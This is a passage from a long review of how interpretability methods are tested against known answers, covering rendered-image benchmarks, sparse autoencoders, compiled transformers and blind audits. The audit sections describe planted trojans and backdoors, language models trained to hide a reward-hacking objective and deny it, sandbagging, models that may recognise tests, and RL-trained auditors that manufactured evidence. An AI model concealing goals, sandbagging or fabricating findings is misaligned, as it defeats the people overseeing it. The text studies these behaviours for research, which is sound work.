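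Object size explains part of the disagreement. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, and the objects that Yang and Kim pasted were a third to a half the size of the scene. When Arras and colleagues considered only large objects, Grad-CAM's score rose to 0.29, still the lowest. The measures also differ. Yang and Kim compared the same region across two networks instead of measuring how much of a map falls inside that region. Methods can therefore rank differently even when the correct answer is known.

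The CLEVR-XAI test also assumes that the network uses the object the question is about. To check this, the team considered only questions about an object's colour, which can't be answered without using that object. The scores of the three best methods rose by at most 0.02, so the team concluded that the network uses mainly the target object for other questions too. This inference is reasonable but somewhat circular, because it relies on the methods under test. To find the tiny cyan sphere, the network may also have to rule out other objects, in which case some relevance outside the sphere would be correct.

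Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, came closer to measuring what the network uses. They rendered 50 invented bird species, each with a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Their training pictures included birds with missing parts, so removing a wing later didn't create an unfamiliar kind of image. They could therefore test the original network, whereas Hooker and colleagues had to train a new one after removing pixels.

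For each picture, they removed one part at a time and recorded how far the score for the right species fell. They then compared these drops with the importance that an explanation gave to each part. If ρ is the rank correlation between the two, averaged over all pictures, the score for correctness is:

correctness = (1 + ρ) / 2

Across 24 combinations of network and explanation method, correctness was a common weakness. The methods tended to find the important areas but couldn't reliably rank them by importance. ProtoPNet, a network that explains its answers by pointing to similar patches in its training images, often matched different body parts in the same test. Of 1,000 patches, only 510 touched the same body part as the patch ProtoPNet matched them with.

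Hesse and colleagues qualify what they call ground truth, acknowledging that removing one part at a time assumes the network processes each part separately, which a real network may not do. If either the beak or the tail is enough for a network to identify a species, removing just one changes nothing, so both appear unimportant. The dataset gives complete knowledge of the input and the concepts, but only an approximation of the mechanism.

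### Can a method find the factors by itself?

Rendered images also let researchers test whether a method can discover concepts without labels. In the late 2010s many tried to discover the factors that a program uses to draw an image, such as shape, size and colour. They trained networks to compress each image into about ten numbers and rebuild it, hoping that a separate number would represent each factor. Researchers call such a representation disentangled.

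Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without added assumptions. Suppose an object's size z₁ and hue z₂ are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. Now define two mixtures:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The mixtures are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A program that starts from u₁ and u₂ and converts them back to size and hue before drawing would produce the same range of images. The images alone therefore can't show which pair the program started from, and they give a learner no basis for choosing size and hue over the mixtures. By the theorem, any set of independent factors with a continuous distribution can be mixed in infinitely many ways that make every new number depend on every old one and leave the images the same.

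The team then trained more than 12,000 networks, using six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random starts on each of seven image collections. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random start accounted for the rest. No measure that worked without labels, such as reconstruction error, reliably identified the networks that scored well. Settings that scored best on one collection did at least as well as a random choice on another in only 59.3% of trials. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that whether a network counts as disentangled can depend on the measure used.

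Researchers also train sparse autoencoders without labels, but the theorem doesn't rule out their success, because sparsity is the kind of added assumption the theorem requires. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are now features that are rarely active together. When only z₁ is active, at strength 1, describing it with the mixtures takes two numbers of about 0.71 each. This raises the sparsity penalty from λ to about 1.41λ, so training favours the original features.

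This works only if the network's concepts are sparse and correspond to directions. Otherwise, the autoencoder still produces a dictionary, but its entries may be wrong. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that features aren't guaranteed to match human concepts unless the autoencoder's assumptions reflect the structure of the data, so researchers have to test for the match directly.

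### The missing curve detectors

InceptionV1's curve detectors make a test with a known answer possible, even without a rendered dataset. The detectors can be ordered by angle, and no neuron covers certain angles. If the network represents curves at every angle, some combination of neurons should respond to curves at the uncovered angles, and a researcher can specify in advance which drawing should activate that combination.

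In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of the network, using activations from ImageNet photographs. The layer with the curve detectors has several branches that process the image in parallel with filters of different sizes. For that layer, Gorton used only the five-by-five branch, where earlier work had found the curve detectors concentrated, and gave the autoencoder's dictionary eight times as many entries as the branch has neurons.

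Gorton then tested the autoencoder features on the same kind of drawn curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used for the neurons, across a range of angles and radii. Some features closely matched known neurons, while others responded most strongly to angles in the gaps between those neurons' preferred angles. To avoid the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues had found in BERT, Gorton also examined photographs from ten levels of each feature's activation instead of only the strongest.

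One neuron in the branch responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an artifact of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with higher sparsity penalties. The third feature became weaker and the other two became stronger, as one would expect if the third was an artifact.

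This is a stronger test than asking whether a feature's description sounds plausible. Researchers usually describe a feature after seeing its examples, and can try another description if the first doesn't fit. Here, the gap in the family gives them an angle before they train the autoencoder, and they can use the drawings to measure whether a feature responds at that angle. The training data had no angle labels, so the autoencoder wasn't directly trained to fill the gaps.

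Gorton describes the results as examples, not a systematic survey, gives no count of the new detectors and doesn't claim to have predicted the gaps beforehand. Gorton also doesn't compare the new detectors with random combinations of neurons, which matters because adding two neighbouring curve detectors with broad enough responses could also produce a direction that responds most to an angle between them. The drawings show what activates the new features, but not whether later layers use them.

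Gorton later trained autoencoders on all the branches together and found that even the most concentrated features had only about 80% of their weight in the five-by-five branch. Gorton considers the published features still valid, but training on one branch misses features spread across several.

Language has some ordered families too, such as numbers and months. But most concepts in text don't lie on a scale, so there is no reason to expect a missing feature between "legal tone" and "sarcasm".

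### Transformers built from programs

None of these tests starts with a known mechanism. The closest vision comes to one that does is the artificial curve circuit whose weights Cammarata and colleagues set by hand. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automated this kind of construction for transformers with a compiler that turns a short program into model weights.

The compiler breaks the program into operations and works out which values each can take. Calculations at a single position become layers of neurons, and steps that move information between positions become attention heads. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream. One example program calculates what share of the tokens so far are "x":

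1. A layer of neurons writes 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere. For the text "xacx", this gives 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. An attention head averages those numbers over all positions up to the current one, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

If an interpretability method reports a different algorithm for this network, the method is wrong. But reserving dimensions for every variable removes superposition, one of the main difficulties in real models. Lindner and colleagues partly restored it by training a map that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed models dropped variables that weren't needed for the task and stored less important ones in superposition, as earlier toy models had.

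*InterpBench* (2024) made the networks more realistic by training them while imposing a known circuit on each. During training, swapping activations inside the chosen circuit has to change the output as the program predicts, and swapping activations elsewhere should have no effect. The collection contains 86 small transformers. One of the methods tested on them was ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, much like the search that Żukowska and colleagues later used on image classifiers. ACDC found the true circuits much more accurately than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep, but did not differ significantly from a faster method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients. Each of these transformers has only one circuit, whereas a language model performs many tasks with the same weights.

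A 2025 benchmark called MIB, by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, compares methods on ordinary language models, using tasks such as choosing the indirect object. One part tests methods for finding circuits, and gradient-based estimates and learned selections of connections did best. The other tests methods for finding where a model stores a variable from a proposed algorithm. Methods trained with labels did best there, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. MIB is more realistic than *InterpBench*, but researchers didn't build the circuits in its models, so its scores measure how well a proposed explanation predicts the effects of interventions, not whether it matches a known mechanism.

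Board games fall between these two approaches. The rules determine the board after every move, so researchers know whether a concept such as "a knight on this square" is present, but not how the model computes it. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves without showing it a board. Probes could still read the state of each square from its activations, and changing those activations changed which moves the model predicted as legal. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) later used models of Othello and chess to score sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders' features recovered much of the board, but less than probes trained with labels did.

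### Artificial activations

To test whether an autoencoder finds the right directions, researchers can skip the network and generate the activations themselves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, made a standard set of these. Each activation a is a sum of known directions d_i, where most of the strengths c_i are zero and b is a constant:

a = Σ_i c_i d_i + b

The set has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and others can be active only when a more general feature is active, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The autoencoders have 4,096 entries, fewer than the number of features, because autoencoders for language models probably also have too few.

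The researchers treated each autoencoder entry as a detector for its closest true feature. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects. The best autoencoders averaged about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for probes trained with labels. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, were the best detectors even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose their entries one after another, reconstructed the activations best but were poor at finding the true features. When the researchers put the same features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations even better and recovered the features less well.

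Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that these failures weaken the common defence that autoencoders struggle on language models because concepts there may not correspond to directions, since every concept in their data does correspond to one. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly those features overlap, so it is unclear which settings are realistic.

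Recovery depends heavily on how the synthetic data is set up. Korznikov and colleagues, whose autoencoders mostly recovered less than a tenth of the true features, packed 3,200 directions into 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time. That space is much more crowded than the one in *SynthSAEBench*. When they made all the directions equally common, one design (TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries active) recovered nearly all of them. Tests with known answers can measure how well an autoencoder works under stated conditions, but not whether a language model meets those conditions.

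Researchers can also use artificial activations to test the benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares 35 autoencoders trained on *SynthSAEBench* with deliberately damaged ones and with a perfect one built from the true features. A sound benchmark should rank the perfect autoencoder first and those with random weights last.

### Editing one attribute of a photograph

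*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses autoencoder features from vision transformers as testable hypotheses about why a network behaves as it does. Klotz and colleagues built a test with known changes to realistic images. They used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one, while keeping its pose and background. In a second set, they removed one kind of object from a busy scene. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand.

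Using ordinary labelled photographs, they first chose up to three features whose combined activity best matched each attribute. Then they checked whether those features switched on or off as they should between the original and the edited picture:

score = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Δ_add is the average change for the attribute the edit adds, and Δ_rem is the average change for the one it removes. If the "spotted" features switch on in 60% of pairs and off in 5%, Δ_add is 0.55. If the "solid" features switch off in 45% and on in 5%, Δ_rem is −0.40. The score is then 0.95 out of a possible 2.

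In tests on the outputs of CLIP, the score was close to zero when the autoencoder was untrained or the activations were random. Older measures did worse on this check. One, which measures whether the images that most strongly activate a feature resemble each other, hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Another, which measures how well the autoencoder preserves similarities between images, gave the untrained autoencoder a higher score than the trained one.

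Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. With TopK autoencoders on birds, the match with labels improved up to 2,048 entries, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. An entry in a large dictionary may match "spotted breast" only because it responds to something else about birds with spotted breasts, which an edited pair can reveal but labelled photographs can't.

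These results still concern concepts, not mechanisms. Klotz and colleagues showed that a feature responds when a bird's breast becomes spotted, but they did not show that CLIP or a classifier built on it relies on that feature. The generator may also have made small changes that the checks missed.

### Would success on images carry over?

| | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Control of inputs | Programs can move, recolour or remove a single part of a rendered image; edits to photographs may change other things too | Replacing a word changes nothing else on the page, but may change the meaning of the other words |
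| Continuity | Angle, size and colour vary smoothly, so researchers can measure a feature's whole response | Tokens change in jumps, and few concepts have a scale |
| Labels | A renderer records every object and part | Programs can label DNA or the state of a board, but not most abstract concepts |
| Realism | Rendered birds and solids are much simpler than photographs | Compiled and imposed circuits are much simpler than those of a language model |
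| Mechanism | Known for a few circuits with weights set by hand | Known for compiled programs and imposed circuits |

Vision has a clear advantage over language in continuity and, for rendered images, in labels, but compiled transformers are ahead in knowledge of mechanism. The advantage in labels is doubtful for ordinary photographs. Zhou and colleagues argue that checking what a feature means can be much harder in vision than in language, because concepts blend together in an image, which has no separate units like words to attach them to.

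The more serious objection is that success on images may be weak evidence of success on language models. A common reply is that these tests are easy, so a method that fails them is unlikely to work on anything harder. Yang and Kim make this argument about their pasted objects, *InterpBench* about its small transformers, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso about their artificial activations. If the argument is right, these tests can rule out methods even if success on them doesn't carry over to harder cases.

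Inferring that a method will fail on a harder case because it failed on an artificial one assumes that the artificial case is easier in every respect that matters to the method. This isn't always true. Grad-CAM failed on CLEVR-XAI's plain solids but was among the best methods on Yang and Kim's pasted photographs, which look more natural. Had researchers seen only the CLEVR-XAI result, they would have rejected a method that works on larger objects. A failure is stronger evidence if its cause would also be present in the harder case, as with Matching Pursuit, which fails because features overlap.

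Few studies have run the same method on both vision and language models, so there is little direct evidence about whether results transfer. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* ran the weight-randomization test on both and concluded that the results for images did not carry over directly to text. In separate studies of sparse autoencoders, Klotz and colleagues found image measures that barely distinguish trained autoencoders from untrained ones, and Heap and colleagues found a similar problem in language, where common scores barely distinguish trained models from random ones.

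Autoencoder rankings differ between the studies. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered features best in *SynthSAEBench*, in line with earlier results on language models, but they generally scored below the other designs in Klotz and colleagues' test, which removed objects from scenes. The studies also used different dictionaries and measures, so the kind of data may not explain the difference. Even so, researchers choosing an autoencoder for a language model shouldn't rely on a ranking from images.

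## Blind audits with planted flaws

Researchers who test a method on images or networks they built themselves usually know what it should find, but someone auditing a real model doesn't. To reproduce the auditor's situation, one team in a blind audit trains a flaw into a model, and people or AI agents who don't know what the flaw is try to find it with a given set of tools. The first team can mark their answers because it knows how the model misbehaves. It doesn't know how the network computes the misbehaviour, so there is still no ground truth about the mechanism. A blind audit measures whether a tool helps someone find a problem, which is the sort of concrete task that Google DeepMind's team recommends.

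### Shortcuts in X-rays

Image classifiers often learn shortcuts. One network meant to detect hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would reveal such a shortcut to an engineer who didn't know about it. They planted three cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each cue marked one class.

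To check whether a network relied on a cue, the team measured the following, where f(x) is the network's answer to image x and j is the class that the cue marks:

spurious score = P( f(x with the cue added) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

A network counted as flawed if adding the cue switched its answer to j in more than 85% of cases, and as normal if no cue did so in more than 10% of cases.

Saliency maps did fairly well when the researchers knew what to look for. On hand X-rays with a tag, guided backpropagation's maps scored 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map marking only the tag (1 means identical), and the plain gradient's maps scored 0.65. But guided backpropagation also scored 0.61 on a normal network that ignored the tag, so its maps could easily suggest a flaw that wasn't there. All the saliency methods did poorly on the blur.

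An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at X-rays without one. On those X-rays, guided backpropagation's maps of the flawed and normal networks had a similarity of 0.75, so there was little difference to notice. The plain gradient's maps differed more, with a similarity of only 0.37. But an engineer with only one network can't make that comparison, and the difference wouldn't point to the tag anyway, because the tag isn't in the picture.

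Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate on a scale from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The researchers warned one group about possible false cues but not the other. In the unwarned group, the median rating for flawed networks was 4 without explanations and 3 with saliency maps, concept scores from TCAV or lists of influential training images, so the explanations raised doubts but did not lead people to reject the network. Even in the warned group, only people using TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which proposes a different way to compare explanation methods, concludes more optimistically that some methods may reveal unknown cues.

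### Trojans in an image classifier

A trojan is a planted bug that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 by altering or relabelling a small share of its training images. Four triggers were patches, such as a smiley emoji meant to make the network label any picture "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin. Four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which was meant to make the network label a photograph "cicada". The patches and styles worked 82% to 100% of the time, and the objects worked 31% to 43% of the time.

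Ordinary test images don't contain emoji patches, so a tool that only explains existing images would not reveal the trigger. The researchers made the test easier for 16 saliency methods by supplying images that already contained the patch. Even then, most were little or no better at marking it than a simple edge detector.

The main comparison tested nine methods that produce images likely to set off the trojan, each starting from the class that the trojan produces. A thousand people took part, in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw one method's images, and the tenth group saw all of them. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would score 12.5%. The best single method reached 49%, and no method worked when the trigger was a style. Feature visualization in its 2017 form showed no convincing success. A version that represents the image with a small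 network instead of a sum of waves was among the best methods, but only when the researchers visualized the output for the class that the trojan produces. Visualizing the inner neurons that most increased that output helped less, partly because many of those neurons had little to do with the trigger.

A follow-up competition challenged others to beat 49% and to identify four secret trojans triggered by objects. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that one entry set a new record by retraining an image generator to produce triggers. That entry and another, TextCAVs, named all four secret objects: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. TextCAVs turns a word into a direction in the classifier's activations and measures how strongly a class's score depends on that direction. The entries still failed to identify style triggers.

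Both successful entries compared the trojaned network with a clean one. TextCAVs, for example, ranked concepts by how much more they mattered to the trojaned network. Someone auditing a network for a shortcut it learned in its original training has no clean version to compare it with.

AI agents have since taken over some of the auditing in vision. For *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built 130 models with 18 types of planted shortcut. Their agent proposes a shortcut, tests it by generating and editing images, then predicts which new images will score high or low. If the predictions fail, it starts again. It usually settles on an answer after two to four rounds. The agent also found shortcuts that nobody had planted in CLIP, which partly recognized teachers by their classrooms, and in the object detector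 YOLOv8, which relied on crosswalks to find pedestrians.

The planted shortcuts in this benchmark are rules added to an existing object detector. For instance, a bird detector might lower its score if a second detector finds no beach. Li and colleagues therefore know exactly what the shortcut is, but training didn't put it into a network's weights. The agent doesn't look at weights or activations anyway. Its method is a good way to investigate behaviour, but the benchmark can't show whether looking inside a network would help.

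### The auditing game

The best-known blind audit of a language model is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), an Anthropic study by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting mistakes in how training scores its answers, and trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

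Four teams are too few to measure how much any one tool contributes, and a team can't repeat the audit after learning the answer. Some of the techniques in the study didn't involve looking inside the model. In user persona sampling, for example, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to withhold information in its replies as an assistant may reveal it when writing as the user. Later in 2025, Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents so they could repeat the audit as often as they liked.

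### Fifty-six models with secrets

Sheshadri and colleagues extended this to 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations and a preference for Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, once with conversations that demonstrate it and once with invented documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train each resulting model not to confess, which gave 56 models.

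The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool, so differences in success are good evidence of how much each tool helped this agent.

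| Extra tool | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Text completion (the model continues raw text), with a helper | 58.0 |
| User persona sampling, with a helper | 53.2 |
| Prefilling (the auditor writes the start of the model's reply), with a helper | 51.6 |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9 |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3 |

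The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts and returns all the answers. Adding it turned three useless tools into the three best ones, partly because in two thirds of runs, agents given the plain text-completion tool never used that tool.

Five tools were used to examine the model's internals. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by between 3.5 and 3.8 points on models with the stronger training. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. But the autoencoder tool reported features from 50 general prompts, so it could easily miss a behaviour that appears only in particular conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues think better versions of their tools could do more.

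### Neurons and written explanations

Two 2026 studies from Anthropic report more encouraging results for examining a model's internals. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether ordinary neurons are useful without a trained dictionary. They chose neurons by the text that activates each one and by its contribution to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers that used labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

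To audit fine-tuned models, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with the same neuron before fine-tuning. The models had backdoors (the language equivalent of trojans), broad misbehaviour from narrow training, or traits picked up from another model's outputs. The neurons helped an auditor find these hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

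*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the autoencoder's list of numbers with text. One language model describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards both for accuracy. In an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions did better than agents with the baseline tools, and could succeed without access to the model's training data.

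### A right answer from a wrong explanation

An auditor can succeed with a tool whose explanations are wrong, because a hint may be enough. One AuditBench behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of the model, the agent found it in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight with sparse autoencoder features. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers revealed the behaviour. The features helped the audit whether or not the model used them to produce its opinions. Two of the text-based tools with helpers led the agent to the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

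The reverse also happened with some models that wrote code to return the expected test results without solving the problem. The autoencoder found clearly relevant features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. A tool's success rate therefore depends on the auditor as well as on its accuracy. The written descriptions make this problem worse because fluent text is easy to believe, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations.

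Audits can also produce false alarms. Steering towards honesty often made AuditBench models report faults they didn't have, which gave the agent false leads. The benchmark doesn't penalize nine wrong guesses alongside a right one, and every model in it has a planted flaw, so it can't measure how often an auditor would report a flaw in a sound model. Adebayo and colleagues could measure false alarms because they included normal networks.

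Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained AI auditors on models with flaws planted in their instructions. When they rewarded alarming findings, or just finding the planted flaw, the auditors learned to manufacture evidence or to state conclusions they hadn't established. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and by using models with no planted flaw in half of the training. The resulting auditor, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms.

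### Are planted flaws easier to find?

Planted flaws are probably easier to find than ones that arise naturally. Casper and colleagues note that trojans tend to create an unusually strong link between trigger and answer. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's activations, whereas a flaw that develops over all of training may be more diffuse. Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning takes advantage of this difference. A developer who suspects the latest round of training can make the same comparison, but it is less useful if the flaw was there before that round.

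The way researchers plant a flaw also affects which tools work. Text completion with a helper succeeded in over 80% of runs on AuditBench models trained on documents, probably because continuing raw text resembles that training. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for clinical use and tested three tools for looking inside them. All three helped to reveal racial bias, but one of them, steering, made age bias harder to find. Models with a planted gender bias revealed less about it if they had kept more of their original quality as chatbots. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) concludes that interpretability results on such models depend strongly on how researchers trained them.

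How tools rank on one kind of planted flaw is therefore weak evidence of how they would rank on another, and nobody knows which kind most resembles the flaws of future models. Failures are also hard to interpret. No method helped people find the style trojans, but people may have trouble recognizing those triggers in any picture.

### What an image classifier can't hide

Vision audits represent some dangers well. A shortcut in a medical classifier can harm patients, and a trojan, like a backdoor in a language model, can go unnoticed until its trigger appears. But a classifier gives the same output for the same image, whoever submits it. It can't deny a behaviour, act differently because it recognizes a test, or deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

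AuditBench covers denial only when researchers have taught it with examples. A model that had developed its own reasons for hiding something might do it differently. Text-based tools may also work less well on other forms of deception. Sheshadri and colleagues cite *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, in which questioning models without looking inside was not enough to identify those that were sandbagging. Lindsey adds that recent models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes reading their output a less reliable check.

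Anthropic's interpretability team now also investigates misbehaviour that nobody planted, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. In these cases, there is no known answer to check the findings against. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the written descriptions suggested that it sometimes believed it was being tested and didn't say so. They therefore checked this finding with independent methods.

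## Re-examining a founding result: InceptionV1 and superposition

Language model researchers took up sparse autoencoders partly because of two examples from InceptionV1: a neuron that responded to cats and cars, and a car feature that seemed to spread into dog neurons. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped find the second example, published an essay arguing that the original group had misread both. The resulting dispute is about what neurons in language models represent, but it also shows which kinds of evidence might have prevented a misreading, if there was one.

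### Two examples from 2020

*Zoom In* rejects the possibility that the cat and car neuron responds to something cats and cars have in common, based on feature visualization. The generated images contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues saw no subtler property behind all three. This is weak evidence that no such property exists, because a person looking at such pictures tends to name the objects in them and can easily miss a shape they share.

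The argument relied more on the car circuit. In the layer after InceptionV1's car neuron, the group found no other pure car neuron. Instead, the car neuron connected strongly to several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Because the network had separated cars from dogs and then apparently mixed them again, Olah and colleagues concluded that the mixing was in some sense deliberate. A polysemantic neuron alone could have meant that the network had never separated the two. They suggested that mixing saved neurons for more important tasks. As long as photographs seldom contain both a car and a dog, a later layer can tell which is present. They hoped that researchers could eventually "unfold" a network into pure features, or train networks that don't mix them.

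Storing a car feature in dog-detecting neurons is useful only if a later part of the network retrieves it. *Zoom In* described how a later neuron could do this but gave no example of one that did.

### What the toy models proved

Two years later, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks really can learn to store features this way. They invented the features, so they knew exactly what there was to find. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then recover it:

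h = W x

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and I_i sets how much an error on feature i counts. Training minimizes L.

The simplest case, two equally important features and one number to store them in, shows why rarity matters. The network could store the first feature and always guess the average for the second. Or it could store both with weights of 1 and −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the network recovers 0.8 and 0, which is exactly right. It makes errors only when both are active. With p = 1 − S for the chance that a feature is active, and b at zero for the shared version, the average losses are:

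storing one feature: p/3 − p²/4

storing both: p²/3

If both features are always active, the loss is 0.083 when the model stores one and 0.333 when it stores both. If each is active a tenth of the time, the loss is 0.031 for storing one and 0.003 for storing both.

The trained networks behaved accordingly. Given 20 features and room for five numbers, a version without the max(0, …) step always kept the five most important features, however rare they were. The full version did the same when features were common, but as they became rarer it stored more than five, starting with the less important ones. It first arranged them in opposite pairs, like the 1 and −1 above, and then in more complicated shapes. The team also trained small networks that computed absolute values while their features were in superposition.

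Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks might be noisy simulations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. But they wrote that it was very unclear what to generalize from their toy models. Their experiment showed that superposition can occur when a network has many rare features and too few dimensions to represent each one separately. It couldn't show that InceptionV1 or a language model meets those conditions.

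If networks use superposition to simulate larger networks, then neurons are the wrong thing to study, and researchers should try to recover the larger network's features, which is what sparse autoencoders are for. Anthropic's 2023 work on language models started from this reasoning, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later applied the method to InceptionV1, where the idea began. There was also evidence from language models themselves. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* searched seven of them for over 100 features and reported that early layers represent many of these features with combinations of neurons, while middle layers seem to have dedicated neurons for some more abstract ones. So if the car circuit turns out to be a mistake, the case for superposition in language models loses its best-known example from a real network but still has other evidence to support it.

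### What Cammarata now argues

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. The 2020 essay had ruled out this kind of shared property. The new reading is risky because someone who looks for a shape that two objects share will usually find one. It also has to explain why the neuron responds to cat legs.

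Cammarata writes that the car circuit was "the only one we showed, and the only one I ever saw", and knows of no other published example with the right structure. The essay's main objection is that no later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons that was supposed to represent the car. If so, the network wasn't storing a car for later use. Cammarata attributes the connections to ordinary generalization, in which the network builds new detectors partly from old ones.

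The strongest evidence in the essay comes from retraining. The last layer of the original InceptionV1 had almost no neurons that the group could interpret. Cammarata blames design flaws that made the deep layers learn badly, and weak tools that made the result look worse than it was. Retraining the network at the same size and on the same data, but with design improvements that later became standard, made 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had forced the network to mix unrelated things, a network of the same size should have kept mixing them.

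Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. The small versions didn't combine unrelated things, such as cars and dogs, in one neuron. This too counts against the toy models as a description of image classifiers, because when the toy models had too few dimensions for their features, they overlapped the features instead of learning coarser ones. But the toy models had no coarser features to learn, since their inputs were independent numbers and nothing in them corresponded to "vehicle".

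The retraining shows that InceptionV1's size didn't make the mixtures necessary. It is weaker evidence about what caused them in the original, because the improved network is a different one. To study the cause, Cammarata retrained the original design and followed its least legible neurons during training, and reports that they began responding to related features too. The essay calls this recursive generalization, and its clearest example comes from language. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call it polysemantic.

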